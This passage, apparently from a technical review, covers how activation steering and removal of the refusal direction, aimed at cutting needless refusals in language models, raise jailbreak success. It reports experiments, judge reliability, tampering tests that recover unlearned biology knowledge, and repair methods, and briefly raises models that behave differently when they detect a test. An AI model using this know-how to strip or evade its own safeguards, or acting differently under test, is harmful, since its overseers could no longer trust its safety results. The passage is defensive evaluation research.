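An adaptive test should develop new attacks against each version of the model, edited and unedited, and allow the same number of attempts on each. Prompts developed against the unedited model may miss weaknesses that the edit introduced. Evaluators should report the attack success rate after one attempt and after many, since a small increase per attempt can become a much larger one over repeated attempts.

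There is less evidence about long conversations and tool use. The main experiments by Goyal and Daumé and by Xiong and colleagues tested harmful requests without long conversations or tools, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) acknowledges that HarmBench focuses on single exchanges of text. Both are still worth including in an evaluation. Text that a model writes under an edit stays in the conversation and can influence later answers, as the steered reasoning did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A user can also spread a harmful task over several questions, none of which looks harmful alone.

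If the model can send emails or run programs, a request it no longer refuses can lead to a harmful action. Evaluators can give it fake accounts and files on an isolated computer, then assess its actions as well as its replies. They should also test whether it follows instructions hidden in a document or web page. Xiong and colleagues warn that steering might change which instructions a model prioritises, for example by making it favour a formatting rule over a safety policy.

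General ability tests are necessary but reveal little about safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined steering a model during fine-tuning to prevent unwanted traits. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, yet steering against hallucination lowered attack success on HarmBench by 39 to 85 percentage points in three models. Steering against sycophancy had small effects that differed across models and safety tests. The drop in attack success was an improvement, but a developer who tested only ability would have missed an equally large deterioration. The paper therefore recommends several safety tests.

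For other traits, Xiong and colleagues suggest testing truthfulness, bias, toxic language, leaks of private information and overconfidence. The evaluators should report gains and losses separately. The entanglement score from *SteeringSafety* counts both, but Siu and colleagues also split its square into two parts:

E² = Harm² + Benefit²

They calculated these parts from the harmful and beneficial changes across 990 measurements, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 showed no change. Harmful changes made up 52% of the measurements but 84.3% of the squared score, because they tended to be larger. A simple count of improvements and declines would have made the side effects look much more balanced.

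### An audit of an edit for security work

The closest published example of a combined audit is *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026). They examined whether reducing refusals helps a model do authorised security work, such as repairing vulnerable code, and what else changes. Their main experiment used 60 prompts on three Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Thirty prompts were authorised security tasks, 20 were ordinary tasks and 10 were harmful requests outside the authorised work.

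They measured refusals, attempts, quality of security work, general ability and unsafe compliance separately. A model that stops refusing may still fail the task, so attempts and successes need separate measures. The next table shows some of their results, averaged over the three models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Security tasks refused | Security score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
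| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 17% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Prompt stating authorisation | 11% | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Random direction removed | 11% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 11% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals no more than a prompt or removing a random direction did. It raised the security score by 0.04 but more than quadrupled unsafe compliance. Removing the random direction left unsafe compliance unchanged, which suggests that the increase was specific to the refusal direction. Without the two comparisons, the lower refusal rate could have looked like a benefit of the edit.

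Fine-tuning worked far better, perhaps because the models failed more from lack of skill than from refusals. They initially refused only 17% of the tasks, so removing refusals could not have raised the score much. Another activation-level edit in the study reached a security score of 0.51 without raising average unsafe compliance, so the poor result does not apply to every such edit.

Isaac and Gervais also set rules for interpreting the results:

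- If refusals fall but the quality of the work does not improve, the developer may claim only that the model refuses less.
- If general ability falls too, the edit may have damaged the model.
- If unsafe compliance rises, the edit has made misuse easier.
- If a random direction has the same effect, the experiment has not shown that the chosen direction matters.

The design is more valuable than the exact figures, because the test used only ten harmful requests and three very small models, and simple rules rather than people scored the answers. Unsafe compliance rose from 3 of 30 answers to 14. In a separate trial with fewer prompts, the edit lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models instead of raising their average.

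### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

The simplest measure is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". This is fast, but it only checks wording. A model can apologize and then give the harmful content, as some steered models did in *The Rogue Scalpel*. It can also withhold help without using any listed phrase, or produce nonsense, and the search would count both as compliance.

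Counting refusal phrases becomes even less reliable after an edit, because the edit can change how the model words a refusal. A model steered towards JSON might refuse with a short error message in a labelled field. A phrase count would miss this refusal and show a loss of safety that had not occurred. Goyal and Daumé recorded both the share of answers without refusal phrases and a harm classifier's ratings, which helps to expose such errors.

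*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a longer list of phrases would not solve the problem, because harmfulness depends on an answer's meaning and nobody can list every phrase that makes an answer harmful. Evaluators therefore use another model as an automated judge.

A harm classifier is a model that developers have trained on requests and answers labelled as harmful or safe. A general model can also act as a judge if evaluators give it written criteria and ask for a verdict. In both cases, the evaluators can turn the judge's next-token probabilities into a score:

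p(harmful) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Here "Yes" means that the answer is harmful. An evaluator usually counts an answer as harmful if the score exceeds 0.5.

Precision and recall measure how well a judge agrees with people. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. Recall is the share of answers people consider harmful that the judge flags. Low precision tends to inflate the attack success rate, and low recall tends to reduce it.

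Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. The results imply the following attack success rates for exactly the same answers:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged | Implied attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of people | – | – | about 270 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | about 315 | 53% |
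| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | about 216 | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | about 50 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | about 18 | 3% |

The three general models missed at least a third of the harmful answers. Gao used small models and did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do much better. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports an older comparison of 100 answers in which GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time.

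Gao recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed harm. A fuller correction is:

estimated true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

This correction brings the HarmBench classifier's 53% back to 45%. Xiong and colleagues used the same classifier. If its precision and recall in their study were the same as Gao measured, their 38.5% attack success rate for steered Llama 3 on direct requests would fall to about 33%, and their conclusion would still hold.

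A judge's accuracy on one set of answers may not carry over to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm.

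The title exaggerates how bad judges are in ordinary use. The researchers labelled only answers that had already passed one judge's filter, which left out the easy refusals. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Still, the finding matters for adaptive tests, where an apparent success may be the judge's mistake. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. The researchers also found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so a vote among judges cannot replace human checks.

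If steering changes the style of the answers, the judge may make more mistakes on one version of the model than on the other, and the comparison will show a difference that does not exist. Evaluators should therefore have people label a random sample of answers from each version without knowing which version wrote which answer.

The sample that people check must include answers the judge considered safe. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 600 answers, and people check 100 of the other 570 and find none harmful. Up to about 3% of the 570 could still be harmful, which is about 17 answers, or more than half the number flagged.

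Labellers also need a clear definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its instructions would not work. This definition is suitable for testing refusals, but estimating real-world harm also requires experts to judge whether the answer is usable.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose an edited model gives no harmful answers to 100 direct requests. If its true rate of harmful answers is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies:

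(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.03. A model with no failures on 100 prompts could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 3%, or 300 harmful answers to 10,000 similar requests. The upper limit after n prompts without a failure is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that researchers in emergency medicine have recommended this rule for events that are rare or have not yet occurred. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

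Comparing two versions of a model is harder than measuring one. Suppose the unedited model gives harmful answers to 2 of 100 prompts and the edited model to 5 of another 100. The rate has more than doubled, but by only three answers. If the edit had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 44% of such tests. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 5%, evaluators would need about 590 prompts for each version.

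Testing both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive, because evaluators can focus on the prompts where the results differ. If the edit has no effect, each of these prompts is equally likely to favour either version. Suppose three prompts changed from a safe answer to a harmful one and none changed the other way. A result this one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), so it is weak evidence. With six changes in the same direction, the probability falls to about 3%.

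These calculations assume independent prompts. Goyal and Daumé paired each of their jailbreaks with the same 100 requests, so their prompts contain less information than the same number of unrelated prompts would. If one jailbreak works unusually well on the edited model, it affects 100 results.

Most tests cannot detect very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two rates of harm, 0.1% and 0.05%, and a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. This result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 43%.

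The paper also derives how many prompts without a failure would give stronger evidence:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Here p is the higher rate, r is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher, and τ is the desired ratio between the two likelihoods. With the same rates and a ratio of 1 to 20, the formula gives about 6,000 prompts. For rare and severe harms, evaluators may learn more from expert testers who look for failures than from thousands of similar prompts.

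### Averages and the worst category

An average can hide a serious failure in one category. Suppose a test has 60 prompts in each of ten categories, and the edited model gives 12 harmful answers. The overall rate is 2%, but if all 12 concern fraud, the rate for fraud is 20%. Random steering in *The Rogue Scalpel* produced similar differences between categories.

Evaluators should report the failure rate for the worst category as well as the average, with the number of prompts used for each. If a model passes all sixty prompts in a category, its true failure rate could still be about 5%. Categories where failures have severe consequences need more prompts than their share of ordinary traffic would suggest.

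Comparing many categories also creates false alarms. If each of ten independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a difference when none exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The developer should retest any category that gives a surprising result, using new prompts. Until that test is complete, the developer should treat a possible failure in a severe category as real.

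### Tampering tests

Testing a model with prompts can find harmful behaviour but cannot show that none remains. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should also alter a model's activations or weights to see what it can do when its safeguards fail. The paper compares this to designing a building to bear several times its expected load.

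Their main experiment tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They used eight unlearning methods to make 65 versions of Llama 3 8B with less knowledge of potentially dangerous biology, then tried to recover that knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six kinds of tampering. They measured the knowledge with a multiple-choice test, on which guessing would score about 25%.

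The original model scored 70%, and the best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored 24% to 32%. The strongest prompt-based attack raised these scores only to between 27% and 39%, so an evaluator who relied on prompts might have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised seven of the eight scores to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but that model's text was often not fluent.

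The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and on 60 when the UK AI Security Institute supplied private prompt-based attacks. Fine-tuning therefore usually, but not always, gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar prompt might achieve.

The evidence for refusals is weaker. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine models, all derived from Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than prompts, but they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of prompt-based jailbreaks. A tampering test therefore cannot reliably show which of two edits will better resist jailbreaks.

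A tampering test, in which skilled evaluators disable the base model's refusals, helps a developer judge how much an edit could matter. If the tampered model gives no useful help with a severe harm, weakening the base model's refusals adds little risk of that harm. If it gives substantial help, the developer needs strong evidence that the edit leaves refusals intact. One tampering test can inform decisions about many edits.

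Users can also tamper with an open-weight model. *TamperBench* (2026) provides standard tests for this and measures both harmfulness and general ability after tampering. Measuring general ability prevents an evaluator from mistaking a broken model for a safe one.

### When to reject an edit

A developer should set the conditions for approval before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that a measured loss is acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* connects tests with decisions by means of an example safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an edit, the argument could rest on four rules:

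- Stop if the edit does not produce a worthwhile benefit, or if a better prompt or a different model gives the same benefit at lower risk.
- Stop if people confirm a usable answer in a category of severe harm that the unedited model reliably refuses.
- Reject the edit unless the upper end of the confidence interval for each increase in harm is below a limit set in advance.
- Reject the edit if it damages an ability or trait that its users depend on.

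The third rule requires the developer to show that the edit stays within the limit. In the example with rates of 2% and 5%, the confidence interval includes a rise of 8 points, so the edit would fail under a limit of 3 points, even though a developer might report "no significant difference" and approve it. If both versions gave harmful answers to 2% of 600 prompts, the upper end of the interval would be about 1.6 points, and the edit would pass this part of the evaluation.

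Testers can stop early when an edit fails, but not because the results look good so far. They also need new prompts if the developer changes a rejected edit and tries again. If an unsafe edit has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten equally unsafe edits passes is about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent.

The amount of testing should depend on the severity of possible harm and on who has access:

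| Situation | Tests | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, few known users, low-severity tasks | Harmless requests, direct harmful requests, fixed jailbreaks and general ability | The team responsible for the product |
| Public hosted service | The full set of tests, with external safeguards on and off | Someone who did not develop the edit |
| Model that could help cause severe harm, or service for vulnerable people | The full set, expert testers and many more prompts in the most serious categories | Independent evaluators advise a senior decision-maker |
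| Release of open weights | The full set and tampering tests, with no credit for external safeguards that users can remove | As above, with stricter limits because nobody can recall the copies |

Model size alone doesn't reliably predict how severe a harm could be, since even a small model can give a dangerous answer to a patient in crisis. If the model can use tools, evaluators should test it with them at every level.

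### When to test again

Xiong and colleagues recommend retesting after any change to the steering vector, its strength or the layers where it is applied. The same reasoning applies to retraining the model, which may change its refusal direction, and to introducing a new system prompt, tool or external classifier, which may interact with the edit in new ways. It also applies to compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware, which changes its activations.

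A second edit requires a new test, even if each edit passed on its own. In the earlier worked example, a jailbreak left a harmful request's score only 0.5 above the refusal threshold. If two edits each lowered that score by 0.3, the model would still refuse with either edit alone but not with both.

Not every change needs the full protocol. After each update, a developer can run a short set of prompts close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, where changes are likely to show first. If the results clearly differ from earlier ones, the developer would then run the full evaluation. When the edit itself changes, the developer should always run the full evaluation for that level of risk, since a short test may miss a new weakness.

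An old result can also become obsolete while the configuration stays the same. The risk changes when a new type of jailbreak appears or the service opens to the public.

### Cost, test recognition and false reassurance

Seven tests with 600 prompts each, run on the unedited model and at three steering strengths, require 16,800 answers. A small organisation can manage this for a small model on its own hardware, and Gao ran all four judges on a single free graphics processor. Adaptive attacks take more computation because each request may need many attempts. Human labelling takes about 13 hours for 400 labels at two minutes each. Running the cheapest tests first saves money, because an edit that fails them needs no further testing.

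The amount of testing required can still be a good reason not to make an edit. A court that switched to a model with fewer unnecessary refusals would also need to check the new model's safety, but it wouldn't have to test every layer and strength of an edit.

A model might detect that it is being tested and refuse more than it would in ordinary use. Comparing it with the unedited model solves this only if both versions detect tests equally often, and an edit could change that. Evaluators can make test prompts resemble real requests in length, style and context. After release, they can also check whether the model refuses similar requests less often in monitored use than it did in the test, which would mean the test result was too favourable. For reasoning models, they can check whether the written reasoning mentions a test, but a model may detect one without mentioning it.

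Passing the evaluation may also make a developer overconfident, because the result applies only to one configuration and a limited set of attacks. Che and colleagues stress that the worst behaviour found with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. The report should therefore state the exact configuration, the number of prompts, the remaining uncertainty and any untested risks.

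The developer can limit the damage from an edit that wrongly passes evaluation by releasing it to a small share of users first, monitoring for misuse and keeping the unedited model ready. An operator can switch off steering at once, but the developer can't undo a permanent weight change in a model that people have already downloaded, so that kind of edit needs a much stricter evaluation before release.

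## Can refusals be reduced without losing safety?

Several methods reduce how much an edit weakens safety, but none has yet clearly made a model refuse fewer harmless requests without weakening necessary refusals. The most successful method repairs an existing steering vector. Its inventors tested it on vectors for traits such as power-seeking, which have little to do with refusal. An edit meant to reduce refusals also has to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. A developer can attempt this by choosing different examples for the vector, limiting the edit to certain requests, or estimating false and genuine refusals separately.

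### Removing the overlap with refusal

If a vector weakens refusal because part of it points against the refusal direction, the obvious repair is to subtract that part:

v′ = v − ⟨v, r⟩r

Here v is the steering vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. In the earlier worked example, v was (−0.8, 0.6) and r was (0.8, 0.6). Their inner product is −0.28, so the repaired vector is (−0.576, 0.768). It no longer changes the refusal score and keeps 96% of the original length.

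The repair is much less effective in real models. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, it removed only 11% to 25% of the average change in attack success. On Qwen 14B with the first jailbreak template, for example, it reduced the average change from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

Even these figures don't show that the models became safer, because the measure counts changes in attack success in either direction. Some of the vectors had made the models harder to attack, and the repair undid part of that improvement.

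### Learning which component to remove

Constrained ablation, the method that Li and Kasneci developed, also subtracts a single direction from the steering vector. But it searches for the best direction to subtract instead of assuming that this is the refusal direction. The search solves the following problem:

minimise S(r) subject to E(r) ≤ ε and F(r) ≤ 0

Each term depends on the direction r that the method removes:

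- S is the safety loss. It measures how much less likely the steered model is than the unedited model to begin its answer to a harmful request with typical refusal words.
- E is the loss of the intended effect. It measures how far the repaired vector's answers differ from the original vector's answers on prompts that call for the intended behaviour. The developer chooses the tolerance ε.
- F is the increase in false refusals. It measures how much more likely the steered model is than the unedited model to use refusal words on harmless requests, and the limit of zero allows no increase.

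The search increases a constraint's weight when the current solution violates it and decreases the weight once the solution satisfies it. After the subtraction, the method restores the vector to its original length, so any safety gain from the repair does not come merely from weakening the edit.

Li and Kasneci ran the search with about 1,800 harmful requests, 1,000 hard prompts from OR-Bench and 800 to 900 prompts for each trait. The search took 90 minutes to two hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. They then tested the method on their three trait vectors, using direct requests and six jailbreaks. The next table gives the average attack success rate, with the rate for the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

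| Version | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Constrained ablation | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The worst-case rate on Qwen 7B rose by 20 points, from 43.5% in the unedited model to 63.5% in the edited one. The paper's text describes the increase as more than 63%, but that figure is the edited model's rate.

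Constrained ablation brought the average below the unedited level on both Qwen models and close to it on Llama. The average could fall below that level because S can become negative, so the search favors vectors that make the model refuse more harmful requests than before. The improvement also held for three automated attacks that Li and Kasneci had left out, which is good evidence that the repair was not specific to the attacks used in the search.

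The repair worked better in some cases than in others. At the highest steering strength, no attack's success rate, averaged over the three traits, was more than 4.6 points above the rate on the unedited model. But with the repaired vector towards accepting correction on Llama, one fixed jailbreak template still succeeded 12.5 points more often than on the unedited model. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this increase, though it was much smaller than the 47.2 points under the original vector.

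The repaired vectors kept most of their intended effect. An automated judge scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, and the repaired vectors changed this score by an average of 105% as much as the originals on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 14B. A tighter tolerance keeps more of the effect but gives up some safety. For power-seeking on Qwen 14B, the tightest setting kept 1.52 of the original 1.64 points of effect and left attack success 2.7 points below the unedited model's, while the loosest kept 0.65 points and left it 4.0 points below.

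### Why the constraints matter

Li and Kasneci also removed the constraints, using the vector towards accepting correction on Llama. The table shows changes from the unedited model. The first and last columns are in percentage points, and the middle column uses the judge's ten-point scale.

| Version | Attack success | Intended effect | False refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
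| Both constraints | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No protection of the effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither constraint | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without constraints, the search produced a vector that made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests it would otherwise have answered. These refusals also defeated the vector's purpose, because a model that refuses to answer cannot show the intended trait. Attack success was only about 2 points lower than with both constraints, so nearly all the extra refusals did nothing to stop attacks. A developer who judged the repair by attack success alone would still have chosen the unconstrained vector, even though it was the worst version.

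A direction learned for one vector doesn't fully repair another, so each new vector needs its own search. The directions that Li and Kasneci found for different traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. Removing the average of these directions from a sycophancy vector on Qwen 7B reduced the rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Removing the direction found for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success 5.5 points below the unedited level.

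### When the wanted effect is fewer refusals

None of the vectors that Li and Kasneci repaired was meant to reduce refusals. Besides the traits already mentioned, they tested vectors that make a model prefer short-term rewards or give shorter answers. Brevity suits the method because it is unrelated to refusal. The original brevity vector raised average attack success on Qwen 7B by 8 points. After the repair, attack success was 12.3 points below the unedited model's, and the answers were just as short as with the original vector.

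A vector that reduces refusals is much harder to repair. Suppose the vector v is (−0.8, −0.6), directly opposite the refusal direction r, which is (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the overlap leaves (0, 0), so the repair removes the danger by removing the whole edit. A real vector would not be exactly opposite to the refusal direction, but the more its benefit depends on opposing refusal, the less of that benefit a repair can keep.

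Li and Kasneci's results on Llama suggest that this problem is real. As a side effect, steering towards the three main traits had reduced false refusals on XSTest's harmless questions by 5.6, 2.4 and 4.4 points. After constrained ablation, the changes were −1.8, +0.2 and −0.2 points, so the repair removed most or all of the reduction. (The table on removing constraints gives −1.8 instead of −5.6 for the first vector before the repair, so that figure is uncertain, but the other two show the same pattern.)

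The search's constraint only prevented false refusals from increasing, so it did not require this side effect to be preserved. A developer could instead require false refusals to fall by a set amount. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it is unclear whether any vector could meet that requirement while keeping attack success near the unedited level. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together along every direction they tested, which gives some reason to doubt it.

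### Including harmful requests in the examples

A developer can also try to build a safer vector from the start. The harmless instructions behind Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector could not show which requests the model should refuse. In a preliminary experiment called STEER-BIND, they instead used 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant answers and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested the resulting vector on Llama 3 8B:

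| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, adaptive jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance vector | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| Vector with harmful examples | 1% | 5% | 76% |

The new vector avoided nearly all the loss of safety, including most of the loss under the jailbreak, although the unedited model's rates differ slightly from those in the paper's main results.

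It is much less clear whether the new vector still reduced refusals of harmless prompts. The unedited model refused two of 100 such prompts and the steered model refused one, a difference that could easily be chance. A vector with almost no effect would have produced similar results in all three columns. Gemma 7B would have been a far better test because it refused 18% of the same kind of prompts before steering.

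Goyal and Daumé's larger experiments support this suspicion. Adding harmful examples preserved jailbreak resistance only where it also made the edit much less effective at reducing over-refusal. These examples are easy to add and may protect refusals of direct requests, so they are worth including, but a developer should not rely on them to protect against jailbreaks.

### Acting only on some requests

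An ordinary steering vector affects every request. Conditional steering, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, first compares the model's activations with a pattern typical of harmful requests. It adds a vector towards refusal only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. (Papers abbreviate both conditional steering and constrained ablation as CAST, although the methods are unrelated.)

Conditional steering depends on how well its trigger works on requests unlike those used to set the threshold. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, found that the trigger can fail badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, it classified many school mathematics problems as harmful requests, and accuracy on these problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. Kwon and colleagues were comparing conditional steering with their own method, and a better threshold might have avoided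 much of the damage. Still, a test with only harmful requests and everyday questions could easily have missed the problem.

Kwon and colleagues' own trigger measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction, averaged over all layers. It left mathematics almost unaffected, and at least 96% of the prompts that activated it were harmful. But it detected only 77% of harmful prompts on Llama and 81% on Qwen. They accepted these misses to avoid disturbing harmless requests.

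That is a sensible choice for an edit that adds refusals, but the consequences of a mistake change when an edit reduces them:

| Mistake | Edit that adds refusals | Edit that reduces refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trigger misses a harmful request | The model keeps its ordinary safeguards | The model responds with weakened safeguards |
| The trigger mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one | The model may refuse needlessly | The model refuses no more than before |

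Suppose a developer applied Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector to Llama 3 except when a trigger detected a harmful request. In their main experiment, attack success on direct requests was 2% without the vector and 38.5% with it. If the trigger missed 23.5% of harmful requests, as Kwon and colleagues' trigger did on Llama 3.1, attack success would be:

0.765 × 2% + 0.235 × 38.5% ≈ 10.6%

This is much lower than 38.5%, but still about five times the unedited rate. The figure also depends on the assumption that the requests the trigger misses are no more dangerous than the rest. A jailbreak could break that assumption if it works on the trigger as well as the model, because the attacker would then reach the version of the model that resists least.

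A trigger based on the refusal direction would probably also switch the edit off for harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, the very requests the edit was meant to help, because they probably align with that direction too. The developer needs a trigger that detects harm rather than impending refusal. Such a trigger is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found evidence that models represent the two separately. However, Kwon and colleagues tested one that compares each prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples, and it missed many harmful prompts, which is more dangerous for an edit that reduces refusals than flagging harmless ones.

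### Changing the edit with the activation

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, avoid a separate trigger. Their method computes a different steering vector for each activation by multiplying the activation by a matrix, which is a grid of learned numbers:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the edited one, Δ is the matrix and λ is the steering strength. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is nearly zero for a large sample of harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. The first requirement is a null-space constraint, which means that Δ can act only on directions in which the sampled harmless activations have almost no component.

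Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers (a, b), b is zero in every harmless activation, and a harmful request produces (1, 2). Let Δ map each activation to the steering vector (0.4b, 0.3b). A harmless activation such as (3, 0) gets the vector (0, 0), so the edit does not change it. The harmful request's activation gets (0.8, 0.6), which pushes it towards refusal.

Sheng and colleagues report that this approach made models refuse more jailbreak prompts than earlier steering methods did, while largely preserving general abilities. The constraint protects harmless prompts only if their activations resemble those in the sample, so the approach could still push a model towards refusing a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject.

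To reduce refusals, a developer could reverse the two requirements, so that the edit is nearly zero for a sample of harmful requests and points away from refusal for harmless requests that the model refuses. This approach is appealing because the near-zero constraint would directly preserve necessary refusals.

But the constraint could also prevent the edit from working. If Δh is zero for two activations, it is also zero for any weighted combination of them. Wrongly refused requests are likely to have activations similar to those of harmful requests. To the extent that these activations are combinations of the protected ones, the edit cannot change them. In that case, the model continues to over-refuse but does not become less safe.

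Jailbreaks would be the more serious weakness. A new jailbreak can produce activations unlike any in the protected sample, and the edit might push them away from refusal. Adding known jailbreaks to the sample would help, but it would also leave fewer directions for the edit to use. Sheng and colleagues designed the method to add refusals, so the reversed version would need its own experiments.

### Separating false refusals from genuine ones

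Partial orthogonalization, one of the methods that Goyal and Daumé tested, is the only one here designed specifically to reduce over-refusal. It first reduces the overlap between the directions for false and genuine refusals:

f′ = f − β⟨f, t⟩t

Here f is the false-refusal direction, t is the genuine-refusal direction scaled to length 1, and β ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the overlap to subtract. The edit removes only the component of the activations along f′.

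For example, let t be (1, 0) and f be (0.6, 0.8). With β = 1, f′ is (0, 0.8), so the edit leaves the genuine-refusal component untouched. But it also leaves the part of the false-refusal signal that lies along t, so some false refusals may remain. With β = 0.5, f′ is (0.3, 0.8), so the edit can prevent more false refusals but also disturbs genuine ones. If the two signals really overlap, no value of β avoids both problems.

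The method still made all four of Goyal and Daumé's models easier to jailbreak, possibly because it estimates t from plainly worded harmful requests. A model may refuse disguised requests partly because of the same general caution that makes it refuse harmless questions with alarming words. Removing this caution to correct mistaken refusals would also remove protection that plainly worded requests do not reveal.

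A related 2024 method by Wang and colleagues takes a vector that adds refusals and subtracts components linked to false refusals. Sheng and colleagues plotted activations before and after this edit and found that it still considerably shifted those for harmless prompts. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence about behaviour, but it illustrates that even a more carefully chosen vector acts on every request.

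### Making refusals more helpful

A developer could also make refusals more useful without changing their number. Kwon and colleagues steered models to refuse harmful requests, explain why and suggest a safe alternative. A shopkeeper wrongly refused an answer about shoplifting methods might then still get advice on preventing theft.

On harmful requests, Llama 3.1 refused about as often as before, but the share of its answers that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. The share of those alternatives that contained unsafe material also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Unsafe alternatives therefore increased from about 2% to 13% of all answers to harmful requests. For Qwen 2.5, which already offered alternatives in most of its answers, they increased only from about 5% to 7%.

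Kwon and colleagues emphasise that safe alternatives on Llama rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, which is an improvement for users. But a longer, more helpful refusal gives the model more opportunities to include something harmful, which an evaluator who counted only refusals would miss.

### A fair comparison between methods

Comparing edits by attack success alone favours those that barely reduce refusals. Any method can look safe if it leaves the model almost unchanged, which a developer could achieve by reducing the steering strength. It is therefore more useful to compare attack success among edits that reduce false refusals by the same amount.

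Suppose an uncorrected vector lowers a model's false refusal rate from 30% to 10% and raises attack success from 5% to 25%, while a corrected vector lowers the false refusal rate only to 20% and raises attack success to 12%. The correction has not helped if the uncorrected vector, applied at a lower strength, also gives 20% false refusals and 12% attack success. The correction would be worthwhile if attack success stayed near 5% at that false refusal rate.

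Such a test should include adaptive jailbreaks, and it needs a model that refuses many harmless requests, so that there is a benefit to measure. Constrained ablation would be a natural method to try first, changed so that it must reduce false refusals rather than only limit them. If the search found no vector that did better than simply lowering the steering strength, that would be good evidence that a single fixed vector cannot produce the wanted effect without the unwanted one in that model.

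## Which defences protect against deliberate edits to activations?

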